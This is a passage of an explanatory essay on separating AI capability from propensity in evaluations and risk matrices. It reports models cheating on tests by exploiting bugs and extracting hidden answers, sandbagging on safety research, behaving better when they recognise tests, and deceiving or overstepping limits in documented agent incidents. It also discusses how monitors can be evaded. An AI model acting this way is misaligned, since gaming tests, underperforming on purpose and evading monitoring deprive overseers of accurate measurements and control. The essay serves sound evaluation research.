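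In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. It counts a model as cheating if it improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The time horizon depended enormously on what METR did with such attempts:

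| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* puts the lowest estimate for the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and the highest at nearly seven working weeks.

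A model's measured success rate can depend on how the evaluator scores cheating. Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at tasks of a certain length. It solves four without cheating, fails six without cheating, and cheats in the other ten. Its success rate is 20% (4/20) if cheating counts as failure, 40% (4/10) if the evaluator discards the attempts that involved cheating, and 70% (14/20) if cheating counts as success. Tasks of this length would fall within the model's 50% time horizon only under the last rule.

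Each rule measures something useful. Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model will do the job in the permitted way, which matters to a customer, but it understates ability if the model cheated on tasks it could have solved. Counting cheating as success measures how often the model gets a passing mark by any means, so the result mixes skill at programming with skill at breaking tests. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating measures how often the model succeeds when it doesn't cheat. That is a good estimate of its overall ability only if the discarded tasks were about as hard as the others, and a model may well cheat most on the tasks it finds hardest.

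If the model in the example had never cheated, it would have solved between 20% and 70% of the tasks, depending on how many of the ten it could have done honestly. No scoring rule can narrow that range, so the evaluator would have to close the loopholes and run the tasks again.

METR does not consider any of Sol's three figures robust. The lowest depends on how well METR detects cheating, and METR believes the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how much a model cheats. Discarding the runs with cheating left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why that figure's confidence interval is so wide. The highest figure is far beyond the range METR trusts its tasks to measure. Sol's tendency to cheat therefore made the capability test nearly useless for the decision it was meant to inform. METR still judged that Sol's abilities were not significantly beyond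 those of other leading models, but it based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

### When a model does not try

A model can also score too low because it holds back, although evaluators often can't tell whether it is deliberately sandbagging. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, a November 2026 post by the blogger thezvi, quotes an OpenAI report on matched coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra met about 16% of the hidden marking criteria when OpenAI presented the work as capabilities research, and about 10% when it was presented as safety research. Telling the model to be careful widened the gap by half. OpenAI's Marcus Williams said there was no evidence of a strategy, and that the model might have found the tasks dubious but not wanted to refuse openly.

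For measuring capability, the gap in performance matters more than the motive behind it. Astra could evidently do at least as well as it did under the more favourable description, so an evaluator who had only the 10% figure would have underestimated its ability.

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* offers a practical definition that allows for this. A capability evaluation should produce an upper bound on how badly a model will score on some measure of risk in a particular deployment. The evaluator then doesn't need to know exactly why a model did poorly in the test, but does need grounds for thinking it won't do much better in deployment. Evaluators have two main ways to get those grounds.

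One is to fine-tune the model on the task before testing it. If the model was holding back, training should reward it for doing better. Redwood Research sets out what has to be true for this to work:

1. A model that would hold back in the test also has to hold back in training, or there will be nothing to correct. This is hard to guarantee with few tasks. If a developer has ten dangerous tasks and trains on five, the model may be underperforming on only one of the other five.
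2. The training has to penalise underperformance. People must be able to demonstrate the task as well as the model could do it, or at least recognise when it could have done better. Neither is likely for a skill at which the model surpasses them.
3. The penalty has to work, so that the model ends up performing close to its real ability.

Fine-tuning can also make a test overestimate a model's ability, since it may teach the model a skill it didn't have. For a safety decision, overestimating ability is usually less dangerous than underestimating it, though it could lead a company to restrict a harmless model.

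The other approach is to look for inconsistencies, either by comparing a model's score with the trend from earlier models or by checking whether it fails easy questions while answering hard ones. This assumes that ability is fairly predictable. Redwood Research points out that many capabilities may not follow smooth trends even in honest models, and that a low score won't look suspicious if nobody knew what to expect. OpenAI's matched tasks are a more direct check because they changed the description but kept the difficulty the same, though they would miss a model that held back equally under both descriptions.

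Redwood Research thought in January 2025 that models could not yet sandbag on carefully chosen tasks. If so, prompting a version trained not to refuse would be enough to measure their ability. That judgement is nearly two years old, and the Astra result is a reason to check it again, even if the model had no strategy.

### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is the corresponding problem for propensity tests. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, trained two models to reason about anti-scheming rules before acting. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that the training cut the rate of covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts relevant information, from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. OpenAI warned that the models might also have become better at recognising tests.

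For recognition alone to explain o3's improvement, the model would have had to recognise at least 97% of the tests (1 − 0.4/13) and behave perfectly in all of them. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn reports much lower rates of awareness, from 1–2% in Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 20.6% in models from an experimental reinforcement learning run. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. When researchers asked a model outright whether it was in a test, it identified standard safety tests 98.9% to 100% of the time, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*. A model that can answer that question may still not notice a test unprompted, so the true share probably lies between these figures. Hobbhahn also reports that models took more covert harmful actions when researchers removed their awareness and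 fewer when researchers induced it, which suggests that recognition contributed to at least some of the good results.

The rates in 2026 are higher still, although laboratories measure them differently. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 gives a rate of 43%, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Anthropic used tools that examine a model's internal computations, and counted only transcripts in which these tools linked recognition of a test to a concrete choice the model made. That is a stricter standard than asking whether a model mentioned being tested, so the 43% is not directly comparable with Hobbhahn's 20.6%. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, also reports more signs of evaluation awareness than in GPT-6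 Astra.

cheema's complaint is that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, which is the number a reader needs.

In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tried to measure the effect by adding one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

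Even the 34% may be too low as an estimate of what Fable 5.2 does when it suspects nothing. Suppose it had already recognised the test in 40% of the runs without the extra line, and cheated in only 7% of those. Its rate in the remaining runs, x, would then follow from:

0.4 × 7% + 0.6 × x = 34%, so x = 52%

On that illustrative assumption, Fable 5.2 would be hardly more honest than Fable 5.1 when it believed the task was real. peralice also ran Fable 5.2 on an ordinary programming task whose scoring happened to have flaws, and the model cheated.

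Anthropic has tried suppressing a model's internal representations of being tested. According to a system card quoted by Igor Ivanov, apparently the one for Claude Opus 4.6, inhibiting one of these representations moderately increased misaligned behaviour, to a rate above the ordinary rate for Claude Opus 4.5 but below that for Sonnet 4.5. Inhibiting other representations, or random ones, had much smaller effects.

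OpenAI has found that tests can make models look less safe than they are, although the evidence above suggests the opposite. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' behaviour in safety tests with their behaviour in similar situations in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. In a test of whether coding agents respect warnings, the gap ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models mentioned being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and only 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

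The results depended on what the model guessed the test was for. When models correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, they succeeded 61.3% of the time. When they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, they succeeded only 22.8% of the time, presumably because they took the warning for part of an attack. When Hsu and Arnesen then varied the instructions, telling the agent only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but naming the right or wrong purpose moved the results substantially in opposite directions.

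The match between tests and real cases was approximate, and the study covered only six models. Still, it rules out simply adding a few points to every rate of misbehaviour, since evaluators don't know in advance whether a measured rate is too high or too low.

A better remedy is to make the test harder to distinguish from real use. In Deployment Simulation, a method described by The Decoder, OpenAI's researchers take real conversations with an older model, remove its last reply and have the new model write one. They tried this with about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of misbehaviour. When the frequency of a problem changed significantly between models, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for standard tests. However, it can only cover situations that users have already brought to an earlier model, so it misses rare ones and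 new uses. Infobae reports that when the model also needs simulated results from tools, inconsistencies in them can reveal that it is being tested. Newer models may also recognise artificial environments that older ones did not, so evaluators have to keep rebuilding their tests.

### A clean record from a weak model

A propensity test can also mislead because the model was too weak to misbehave. Grok 4 Fast's clean record in SysAdmin is a possible example. Counting failed attempts as well as successful ones doesn't fix this. An agent has to notice an opportunity before it can attempt anything, and noticing takes ability:

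rate of attempts = chance of noticing an opportunity × chance of taking it once noticed

Suppose an agent notices a flaw in the scoring on 2% of its jobs and exploits half of the flaws it notices. It will cheat on 1% of jobs. If the next version notices a flaw on 60% of jobs and still exploits half of them, it will cheat on 30%. A company that had approved the first version because of its 1% rate would have had no warning of this increase, although the agent's tendency to exploit the flaws it notices had not changed.

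Evaluators can look for such a tendency by telling the agent about the flaw and saying that exploiting it is against the rules. A weak model and a strong one then face the same choice. PropensityBench did something similar by giving every model the forbidden tool. But a conspicuous opportunity is also a clue that the situation is a test, so reducing one kind of interference may increase the other. Running the test both with and without the hint would at least show how much a model's results depend on what it notices.

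Greater ability can therefore push a measured rate in either direction. A more capable model finds more opportunities, which raises the rate, but it may also recognise more tests, which can lower it. METR found Sol's frequent and fairly overt misbehaviour reassuring in one respect, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice more worrying tendencies. METR said it could become more concerned if future models showed much less misbehaviour, since they might have learnt to evade detection. Evaluators therefore need other evidence to tell whether a model that shows less misbehaviour is better behaved or harder to catch.

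### Which tests can we trust?

Evan Hubinger anticipated much of this in *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023), which sorts evaluations by what must be true of the model for their results to be reliable.

| Kind of evaluation | What it can measure | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Observing behaviour without extra training | Capability or alignment | The model is not gaming the test |
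| Observing behaviour after reinforcement learning on the task | Mainly capability | The model does not avoid the behaviour that training would reward |
| Observing behaviour after training on examples of the same kind as the test | Capability | The model cannot interfere with how training changes it |
| Checking how well people understand the model's workings | Potentially alignment | Hubinger leaves this open |

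He considered training on examples the most trustworthy behavioural method, because a model would need very detailed knowledge of its own training to resist it. He expected such tests to stay reliable until models were well beyond human ability. Reinforcement learning is less secure because it can only reward behaviour that the model produces, but it only requires evaluators to be able to grade the task, not supply examples of it.

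None of this helps much with testing alignment. If you train a model to copy itself to another server, you learn whether it can, but you can no longer tell whether it would have done so by default. An alignment test therefore has to avoid training the model to do the behaviour being tested, and then nothing penalises a model for pretending to be aligned. Hubinger adds that some features of the real world are easier to recognise than to fake, so a sufficiently cautious model should be better at telling tests from real use than evaluators are at disguising the tests. He concludes that developers can rely on capability tests while models are too weak to cause a catastrophe, but will later need to understand what is going on inside them.

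The evidence since 2023 mostly supports him about alignment tests. Models recognise many tests, and in some experiments they behave better when they do. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026, for Apollo Research and OpenAI) says that awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of behavioural alignment tests. Redwood Research has argued that many such tests share similar weaknesses, so even together they add little assurance. It also notes that investigators in one recent exercise failed to identify a model with a deliberately planted flaw, although earlier exercises had often succeeded.

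Hubinger's confidence in fine-tuning now seems somewhat less justified. Redwood Research worries less about models interfering with their own training than about "more boring failures": there may be too few examples to train on, or the model may do worse by imitating people than by using its own methods. METR's test of Sol suggests another difficulty. METR didn't train Sol on the tasks, so the result doesn't count against Hubinger's preferred method. But reinforcement learning on tasks with exploitable scoring would reward cheating, and could make the score even harder to interpret. Fine-tuning can therefore help when a model doesn't try, but when a model tries the wrong thing, it helps only if the scoring is sound or the examples are honest solutions.

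Hubinger's pessimism about behavioural alignment tests may also be too sweeping. He thought that any situational awareness could lead a model to game them, but in Hsu and Arnesen's experiment awareness alone made no significant difference, and Deployment Simulation correctly predicted most changes in ordinary misbehaviour. Neither result is much evidence about a model that is deliberately trying to fool its evaluators, the case Hubinger cares about most. But behavioural tests are clearly somewhat informative about the everyday faults of current models.

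### Separation at a higher price

Ability and propensity can still be separated even though each can distort measures of the other. METR could only see the problem with Sol's result because it labelled the cheating separately. But if different teams test the two, they need to share their findings. The team measuring ability needs to know how often the model cheated or held back, and the team measuring propensity needs to know what the model could have noticed and whether it recognised the test.

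Measuring ability before tendencies can help. Redwood Research suggests that evaluators could, in theory, measure how well a model can evade detection, and use the result to decide how far to trust its good behaviour in alignment tests. That behaviour is stronger evidence if the model cannot fool an assessment even after training to do so. This applies the inability argument to the test instead of to the harm, and the argument likewise stops working once the model can both recognise an assessment and conceal what it would otherwise do. More behavioural testing of either abilities or tendencies will then add little, and evaluators will need evidence from the model's internal workings, its training or its record in real use.

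Much of that evidence is available only inside the companies. METR says outsiders cannot use pre-release testing to check whether a model has merely learnt to evade monitoring, because this takes deep access to internal systems. METR's own post on Sol needed OpenAI's approval before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions. In November 2026, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* described one attempt to provide more access. Staff from Transluce, an outside research organisation, are to spend six weeks at OpenAI's offices examining how well the company's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking.

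## Risk matrices built on capability and propensity

A company that has measured what a model can do and what it tends to do still has to turn the results into a decision. Many organisations use a risk matrix, a grid that rates each hazard by its likelihood and its severity. A company worried about cyber incidents might use this one:

| Chance in a year | Harm under $1 million | $1 million to $100 million | Over $100 million |
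|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10% | Medium | High | High |
| 1% to 10% | Low | Medium | High |
| Below 1% | Low | Low | Medium |

Anyone can read such a grid, and managers can agree beforehand that every "high" hazard needs action. But Cox (2008) pointed out in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that little research had checked whether matrices improve decisions, although organisations used them to assess risks in areas as different as highway construction and terrorism.

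Cox showed that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps under 10%. In the grid above, a 2% chance of losing $2 million and a 9% chance of losing $90 million are both rated "medium", although the expected losses are $40,000 and $8.1 million.

A matrix can also rank hazards in the wrong order. An 11% chance of losing $2 million is "high" on this grid, although its expected loss is $220,000 and the "medium" hazard's is $8.1 million, about 37 times as much. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats an example from Cox, based on a US military standard, of two fuel-leak hazards ranked in the wrong order.

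Cox also argued that the categories are a poor basis for dividing a safety budget, and that because they depend on subjective judgements, two people may give opposite ratings to the same risks.

Risk matrices do worst when the more severe hazards are the less likely ones. Cox found that they can then be "worse than useless", leading to worse decisions than random choice. Suppose a company scores likelihood and severity from 0 to 1, and the two scores add up to 0.75 for every hazard on its list. It rates a hazard "medium" if either score is above 0.5 and "low" otherwise. A hazard with scores of 0.4 and 0.35 is rated low, and one with scores of 0.6 and 0.15 is rated medium, but the product of the scores is 0.14 for the first and only 0.09 for the second. Every medium hazard on this list is a smaller risk than every low one, so the company would do better to choose at random which hazards to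 address first than to follow its ratings.

Eight to Late (2009), a practitioner's blog, notes that such lists are quite common, because many situations mix likely but minor risks with unlikely but serious ones. The risks from AI agents may well form such a list, since agents often cheat on tests in small ways but have rarely attacked an outside company.

Talbot, a risk consultant, objects that Cox's paper used poorly defined scales. Clearer definitions would help raters agree, but they would not prevent the reversals in these examples, because every boundary in them is already an exact number.

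### Where ability and inclination enter the grid

For harm that a model starts on its own, the two ratings in an ordinary matrix cover three quantities:

expected harm = chance of an attempt × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm if it succeeds

Propensity drives the chance that a model attempts harm. Capability limits the chance that the attempt succeeds and how severe the harm can be, since a model that can only crash a website will do less damage than one that can take over a power station. Affordances and safeguards also affect the risk.

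The likelihood rating in an ordinary matrix combines attempts and successes, so it has the same problem as the bundled test on which the two models both scored 8%. A company can avoid this by giving each its own column.

A matrix that lists power-seeking as a row among abilities such as hacking is harder to repair. Suppose that each year an agent has a 2% chance of breaking into another company unasked, which would cost $50 million, and a 1% chance of copying itself to an outside server, which would cost $100 million. Suppose also that it would do either only because it tends to seek access it doesn't need. Each hazard has an expected cost of $1 million a year, so the total is $2 million.

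Now someone adds a row for power-seeking. They have to rate its severity by the harm it would lead to, which is the break-ins and the copying. The new row therefore adds another $2 million, making the total twice the real figure. The matrix now includes power-seeking twice, as a hazard and as the reason the other hazards are likely.

This double counting can distort the choice of remedies. Retraining the agent to remove the tendency would seem to prevent $4 million of expected harm when it would really prevent $2 million, so the company might choose it over a better, cheaper measure. The double counting matters less if nobody adds up the rows or compares remedies by their totals, but power-seeking may still get more of the managers' attention than it should.

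Raters could leave the model's inclinations out of the hacking row and consider only human hackers. That would work if every rater did it, but they can't tell from the name "hacking" that they should.

An AI system with unauthorised power can reasonably be considered a hazard even before it uses that power, but the row should name the event, for example "the agent controls accounts that nobody allowed it to use". The tendency to seek power would affect how likely that event is, just as it affects the likelihood of a break-in. In general, a matrix works better if its rows are events, and abilities and tendencies appear only in the estimates of each event's likelihood and severity.

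### When a person supplies the intent

Misuse needs a different matrix. The chance of an attempt depends mainly on how many people want to cause harm and can use the model. The model's own propensity matters in another way, through its tendency to help them:

expected harm from misuse = number of attempts × chance that the model helps × increase in the chance of success × harm per success

The third term is the increase in an attacker's chance of success, because some attackers would succeed without the model. Suppose 200 people a year try to use a model to break into companies. The model helps in 10% of cases, and its help raises the chance of success from 1% to 6%. The model causes one extra break-in a year (200 × 0.10 × 0.05). If the attackers get a version that never refuses, that version causes ten.

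The same model can therefore belong in very different cells of the two matrices. Model A, which hacks only on request, is a serious misuse risk and a small misalignment risk. Model B, whose unrequested break-in failed, would help a criminal very little, but its misalignment rating could get much worse as soon as it wrote better code. A matrix with one "hacking" row for both causes would have to average the two ratings or use the worse one.

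Companies that base thresholds on capability assume that someone will want to do harm, so they don't have to estimate how many people will. Shevlane and colleagues make the same assumption in their worst-case heuristic. This is sensible if the harm would be catastrophic, but it doesn't help rank lesser risks.

When analysts do want to estimate an attacker's behaviour, multiplying separate factors can mislead them. In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) criticised a formula that calculates terrorism risk by multiplying the chance of an attack, the chance that it succeeds and its consequences. They objected that attackers choose when to act. A patient attacker may wait until success is nearly certain, while an impatient one attacks at worse odds. The chance of success "given that it occurs" therefore depends on the attacker's decision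 rule, which the formula omits.

One of their examples shows how much this can matter. An attacker can carry out plan A, with a 30% chance of success, or plan B, with a 60% chance. With no defences, either plan would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, which cuts the deaths from that plan to 100,000, or partly against both, which cuts the deaths from either to 200,000. Plan B looks like the attacker's best choice, so under a conventional analysis the defender should put everything into defending against it.

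But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether plan B will work. There is a 60% chance that it will, and he then uses it. Otherwise he switches to plan A. The expected number of lives saved by each defence is:

- defending only against B: 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000
- defending partly against both: 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000

The conventional recommendation is worse because it leaves out what the attacker may learn. People who misuse AI can also learn by trying several models and many prompts in private. They can then use only what works, so an average success rate over all prompts would understate their chances. Brown and Cox also describe an attacker who picks whichever plan the defender's own analysis ranks as most likely to succeed. A public ranking of AI models by hacking skill might guide an attacker's choice of model in the same way.

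For cases like this, they advise working out a range of plausible attack probabilities and choosing the defence with the smallest maximum expected loss. A company could do the same with misuse by asking which safeguards hold up under several assumptions about who is attempting it.

### Threat as capability times intent

Defence analysts combined ability and intention in a formula long before anyone applied one to AI. Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, traces it to a 1958 paper on disarmament by the political scientist J. David Singer:

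threat perception = estimated capability × estimated intent

Singer's formula multiplies estimated capability by estimated intent, so perceived threat is zero if either estimate is zero. A country could therefore stop seeming threatening by giving up its weapons or by convincing others that it would not use them. Because both factors are estimates, a peaceful country may look dangerous if its neighbours misjudge what it wants.

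Scholars have long disputed whether anyone can estimate intent well enough to use such a formula. Nuclear power technology can also be used to make bombs, so inspectors may know what a country has built without knowing why. Robert Jervis wrote in *Deterrence and Perception* that judging what would count as harm is generally easier than estimating whether a country will carry out its threats. He also argued that decision-makers tend to perceive what they expect, so an estimate of intent may reflect the estimator's expectations more than the country's intent.

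However, an analysis of capability alone can miss what matters most. Yarhi-Milo, who studies how governments judge their adversaries, observes that the twentieth century might have looked very different if British leaders had understood the scope of Nazi Germany's intentions in the 1930s. Saperstein (1994), in *Mathematical modeling of the effects of "capability" and "intent"*, notes that the usual mathematical models of arms races tracked only military capability and could not represent the change from competitive peace to war.

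Terrorism researchers had the same dispute more bluntly. Barry Ezell had argued that intelligence analysts take account of what terrorists know. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), Brown and Cox replied that analysts cannot take account of what only the terrorists know, and cited research by Philip Tetlock that found expert forecasts of political conflict slightly less useful than random guesses. Ezell had also pointed to a US military forecasting system that aimed for 80% accuracy. Brown and Cox quoted an evaluation of that system, according to which a naive model could come close to the target mainly by predicting that whatever was happening would continue. A model that always predicts no change misses the start and end of every conflict.

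That last problem applies to AI as well. A forecast that each new model will behave like the previous one would probably be right most of the time, but it would fail whenever a new tendency appeared. It would have missed the attack on Hugging Face, for example.

AI evaluators have advantages that intelligence analysts lack. They can put a model in the same situation many times, vary one detail at a time, and sometimes examine its internal computations. But these advantages shrink when a model recognises that it is being tested, and they don't help much with situations the evaluators never thought of. Intent is probably easier to estimate for today's AI models than for governments, though it is still harder to estimate than capability.

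Doubts about estimating intent are not a reason to leave it off the list of risk factors. The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) found it suitable to break risk down into threat, vulnerability and consequences, and expressed risk as a function of the three, not necessarily their product. An analyst can accept that all three matter and still think multiplying rough guesses gives a false impression of precision.

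### Means, motive and opportunity

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, used this kind of breakdown without multiplying anything. It examined whether agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. The four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, and shared private information about how they used and monitored AI.

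METR sorted its evidence into means, motive and opportunity, as a detective might. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the main findings under each.

| | Question | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| Means | What harmful actions could the agents take? | They could finish some software projects that would take experts days or weeks, but were significantly weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating opponents |
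| Motive | Might they attempt harmful actions? | On hard tasks they routinely deceived people or overstepped limits, but METR knew of no egregious attempts to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios |
| Opportunity | Could an attempt succeed despite safeguards? | Monitoring caught many harmful actions, but varied in quality, and agents could in principle disable or fool it |

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust, for example by keeping a large one hidden from an active investigation. METR expected this limit to weaken substantially within months.

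The limit on robustness came from capability, and the judgement on motive came mostly from observing agents in ordinary work and in tests of skill. METR put little weight on propensity benchmarks or staged demonstrations of misalignment. This choice is significant because those benchmarks are the most direct attempts to measure propensity. It avoids the worry that a model behaves differently in an obvious test of its character, but it gives up the benchmarks' main advantage, a known number of opportunities to misbehave.

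METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a database used for the report, lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. METR found 18 in its own capability tests and 24 in public documents, and companies in the assessment anonymously shared the other two. METR excluded cases from tests designed to provoke misbehaviour.

METR graded each incident on "overreach", how far the agent knowingly went beyond what it was supposed to do, and "deception", what it did to avoid detection or hide its actions. Each has four tiers, based on how much oversight would have been needed to catch or stop the agent. The lowest covers staying within the task's bounds, and the highest covers resisting an active investigation or an effort to shut the agent down. Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user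 even on closer inspection. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every incident.

These grades mix ability with inclination. Within each tier, an AI grader scored overreach by how hard it would have been for a person to do the same, and deception by how hard it would have been to detect reliably. A skilled agent and a clumsy one that tried the same thing could therefore get different scores. This is defensible for deciding how much oversight a company needs, since a monitor has to handle what agents manage to do, but it makes the grades less useful for comparing how badly agents are inclined to behave.

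The incidents are also weak evidence of how often agents misbehave. METR picked the most interesting cases from more than 100 solutions in its own tests that it judged to be cheating, and nobody knows the total number of tasks from which the public incidents came. Of the 24 public incidents, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, which probably has more to do with how much Anthropic publishes than with how its models behave. METR cannot rule out that companies missed or did not disclose much worse incidents.

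METR also acknowledges limits on its independence. Any company could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its private information. METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the main assessment, partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies. But the companies could not veto the report, which METR considers an improvement on earlier arrangements.

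The July attack on Hugging Face is some evidence that METR's judgement was sound. The agents clearly had considerable means and something that worked like a motive, although this was not quite a rogue deployment, because OpenAI had launched them itself. But an assessment that uses words such as "plausibly" is hard to prove wrong, and a company cannot use it to work out whether its next model is twice or ten times as dangerous.

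### A score that multiplies three factors

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to produce such a number in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*. They divided the risk of losing control into three factors with 13 aspects, and measured these with 29 tasks.

| Factor | Aspects |
|---|---|
| Misaligned motive | Curiosity, self-preservation, power-seeking, bias in favour of AI, sycophancy |
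| Harm-enabling capability | Autonomy, cyber capability, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats |
| Monitoring evasion | Situational awareness, sandbagging, deception, persuasion, sabotage |

Every task gives a score from 0 to 1. The researchers average the task scores within each aspect, average the aspects within each factor, and then multiply:

loss-of-control score = motive × capability × evasion

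A model with factor scores of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5 would get 0.12, the product of the three. They multiply the scores because they think loss of control requires all three factors, so a model that completely lacks any one of them should score zero. The models they tested scored between 0.06 and 0.17.

To check whether the score predicts anything, they ran 13 models through 400 test cases in contained simulations, with 20 cases for each of 20 scenarios. The scenarios covered an agent's unauthorised development of its own abilities, attacks on competing agents, hidden schemes and collusion. A case counted as a failure only if the agent carried out the dangerous act and a monitor, another AI model, did not detect it.

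Across the 13 models, the score correlated strongly with the average failure rate, at 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.54 to 0.95, so the true relationship could be moderate or nearly perfect. Even this interval assumes that the models are independent, and five of them belong to Alibaba's Qwen family.

When the researchers compared scores and failure rates for each model in each scenario, the correlation fell to 0.57, ranging from 0.51 to 0.64 across the four types of scenario. At 0.57, the score accounts for about a third of the variation in failure rates. Some of the drop is noise, because a failure rate estimated from 20 cases can easily be ten percentage points off. Still, the score seems to predict which models are risky better than it predicts where a particular model will fail.

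The score is not a probability either. Qwen3.5-27B failed in 32% of cases, although no model scored above 0.17. A company could use the score to rank models, but it would need other evidence to estimate how often they will cause trouble.

#### What the factors contain

The evasion factor mixes skills with conduct. Situational awareness is mostly a skill, and Huang and colleagues measure it by asking models to identify monitoring scripts or recognise which stage of development they are in. Sandbagging is conduct, and they measure it by how much worse a model does when it believes someone is watching. The persuasion tests measure a skill that models are told to use. On average, the models scored 0.71 for situational awareness, but 0.18 for sandbagging and 0.21 for sabotage.

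Averaging these five scores can hide whether a model is able to evade a monitor or inclined to. Suppose one model scores 0.9 on situational awareness and persuasion and zero on the other three aspects, while another scores 0.36 on all five. Both get 0.36 for evasion, but the first could probably evade a monitor and shows no sign of doing so, while the second already does so some of the time. The researchers observe that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had strong situational awareness but was much less willing to act on it than Gemini 3 Pro.

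Some of the motive tasks are also doubtful. One measures curiosity by how often a model asks a clarifying question when a request is ambiguous. An agent that checks what its user wants would therefore score higher for misaligned motive than one that guesses, even though users would usually prefer it to check.

The simulations that supply the failure rates have a similar problem, because some of them suggest the harmful action to the agent. In one, the agent must analyse a malware sample and destroy it, but the system prompt tells it to save the dangerous part in a hidden folder before deleting the file. An agent that does this is following an instruction, so its failure is weak evidence of an inclination to hide things.

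The failure rate is also a bundled measure, since it requires both a dangerous act and a monitor that misses it. A model that attempted every dangerous act but was always caught would have a failure rate of zero.

#### What separate scores make possible

Scoring the factors separately let the researchers see effects that a single score would have hidden. When three Qwen models wrote out extended reasoning before answering, the average score for misaligned motive was 18% to 33% higher than without it, and bias in favour of AI increased the most. Reasoning also generally improved capability, particularly autonomy.

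If reasoning raised a model's motive score by a third and its capability score by a tenth, its overall score would rise by nearly half, even if its evasion score stayed the same. This is some evidence against the hope that reasoning makes models behave better. But all three models come from one family, and many of the motive tasks are multiple-choice questions. Reasoning before choosing may make a model's answers more consistent without making it more likely to act on them.

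Separate scores also helped target remedies. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B against only the three motive aspects on which it scored above 0.3. This cut its failure rate from 32% to 25%, as much as training against all five aspects, with less damage to general ability. The model's average on five ordinary benchmarks fell from 86.2 to 85.7 after the targeted training, compared with 83.5 after training against all five.

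They then told the monitor to watch for deception and persuasion, the model's two highest-scoring forms of evasion. This lowered the failure rate only to 30% on its own, but to 22% when combined with the targeted training. A company that had only the overall score would not have known which aspects to train against or what to tell the monitor.

### When the product of the averages is wrong

Even with clean measurements, multiplying average attempt and success rates can give the wrong answer, as it did for the agent that attempted break-ins only on impossible jobs. In a second paper, *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* (2008), Cox objected that the formula, as applied to terrorism, does not adjust for correlations among its factors. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they leave the finer interactions between motive, capability and evasion out of their formula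 for now and defer them to later work.

Suppose an agent works equally often on two company networks, and evaluators know how often it attempts a break-in on each and how often its attempts succeed.

| | Attempt rate | Success rate | True rate of break-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched: network 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Matched: network 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Matched: average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.41 |
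| Reversed: network 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Reversed: network 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Reversed: average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.09 |

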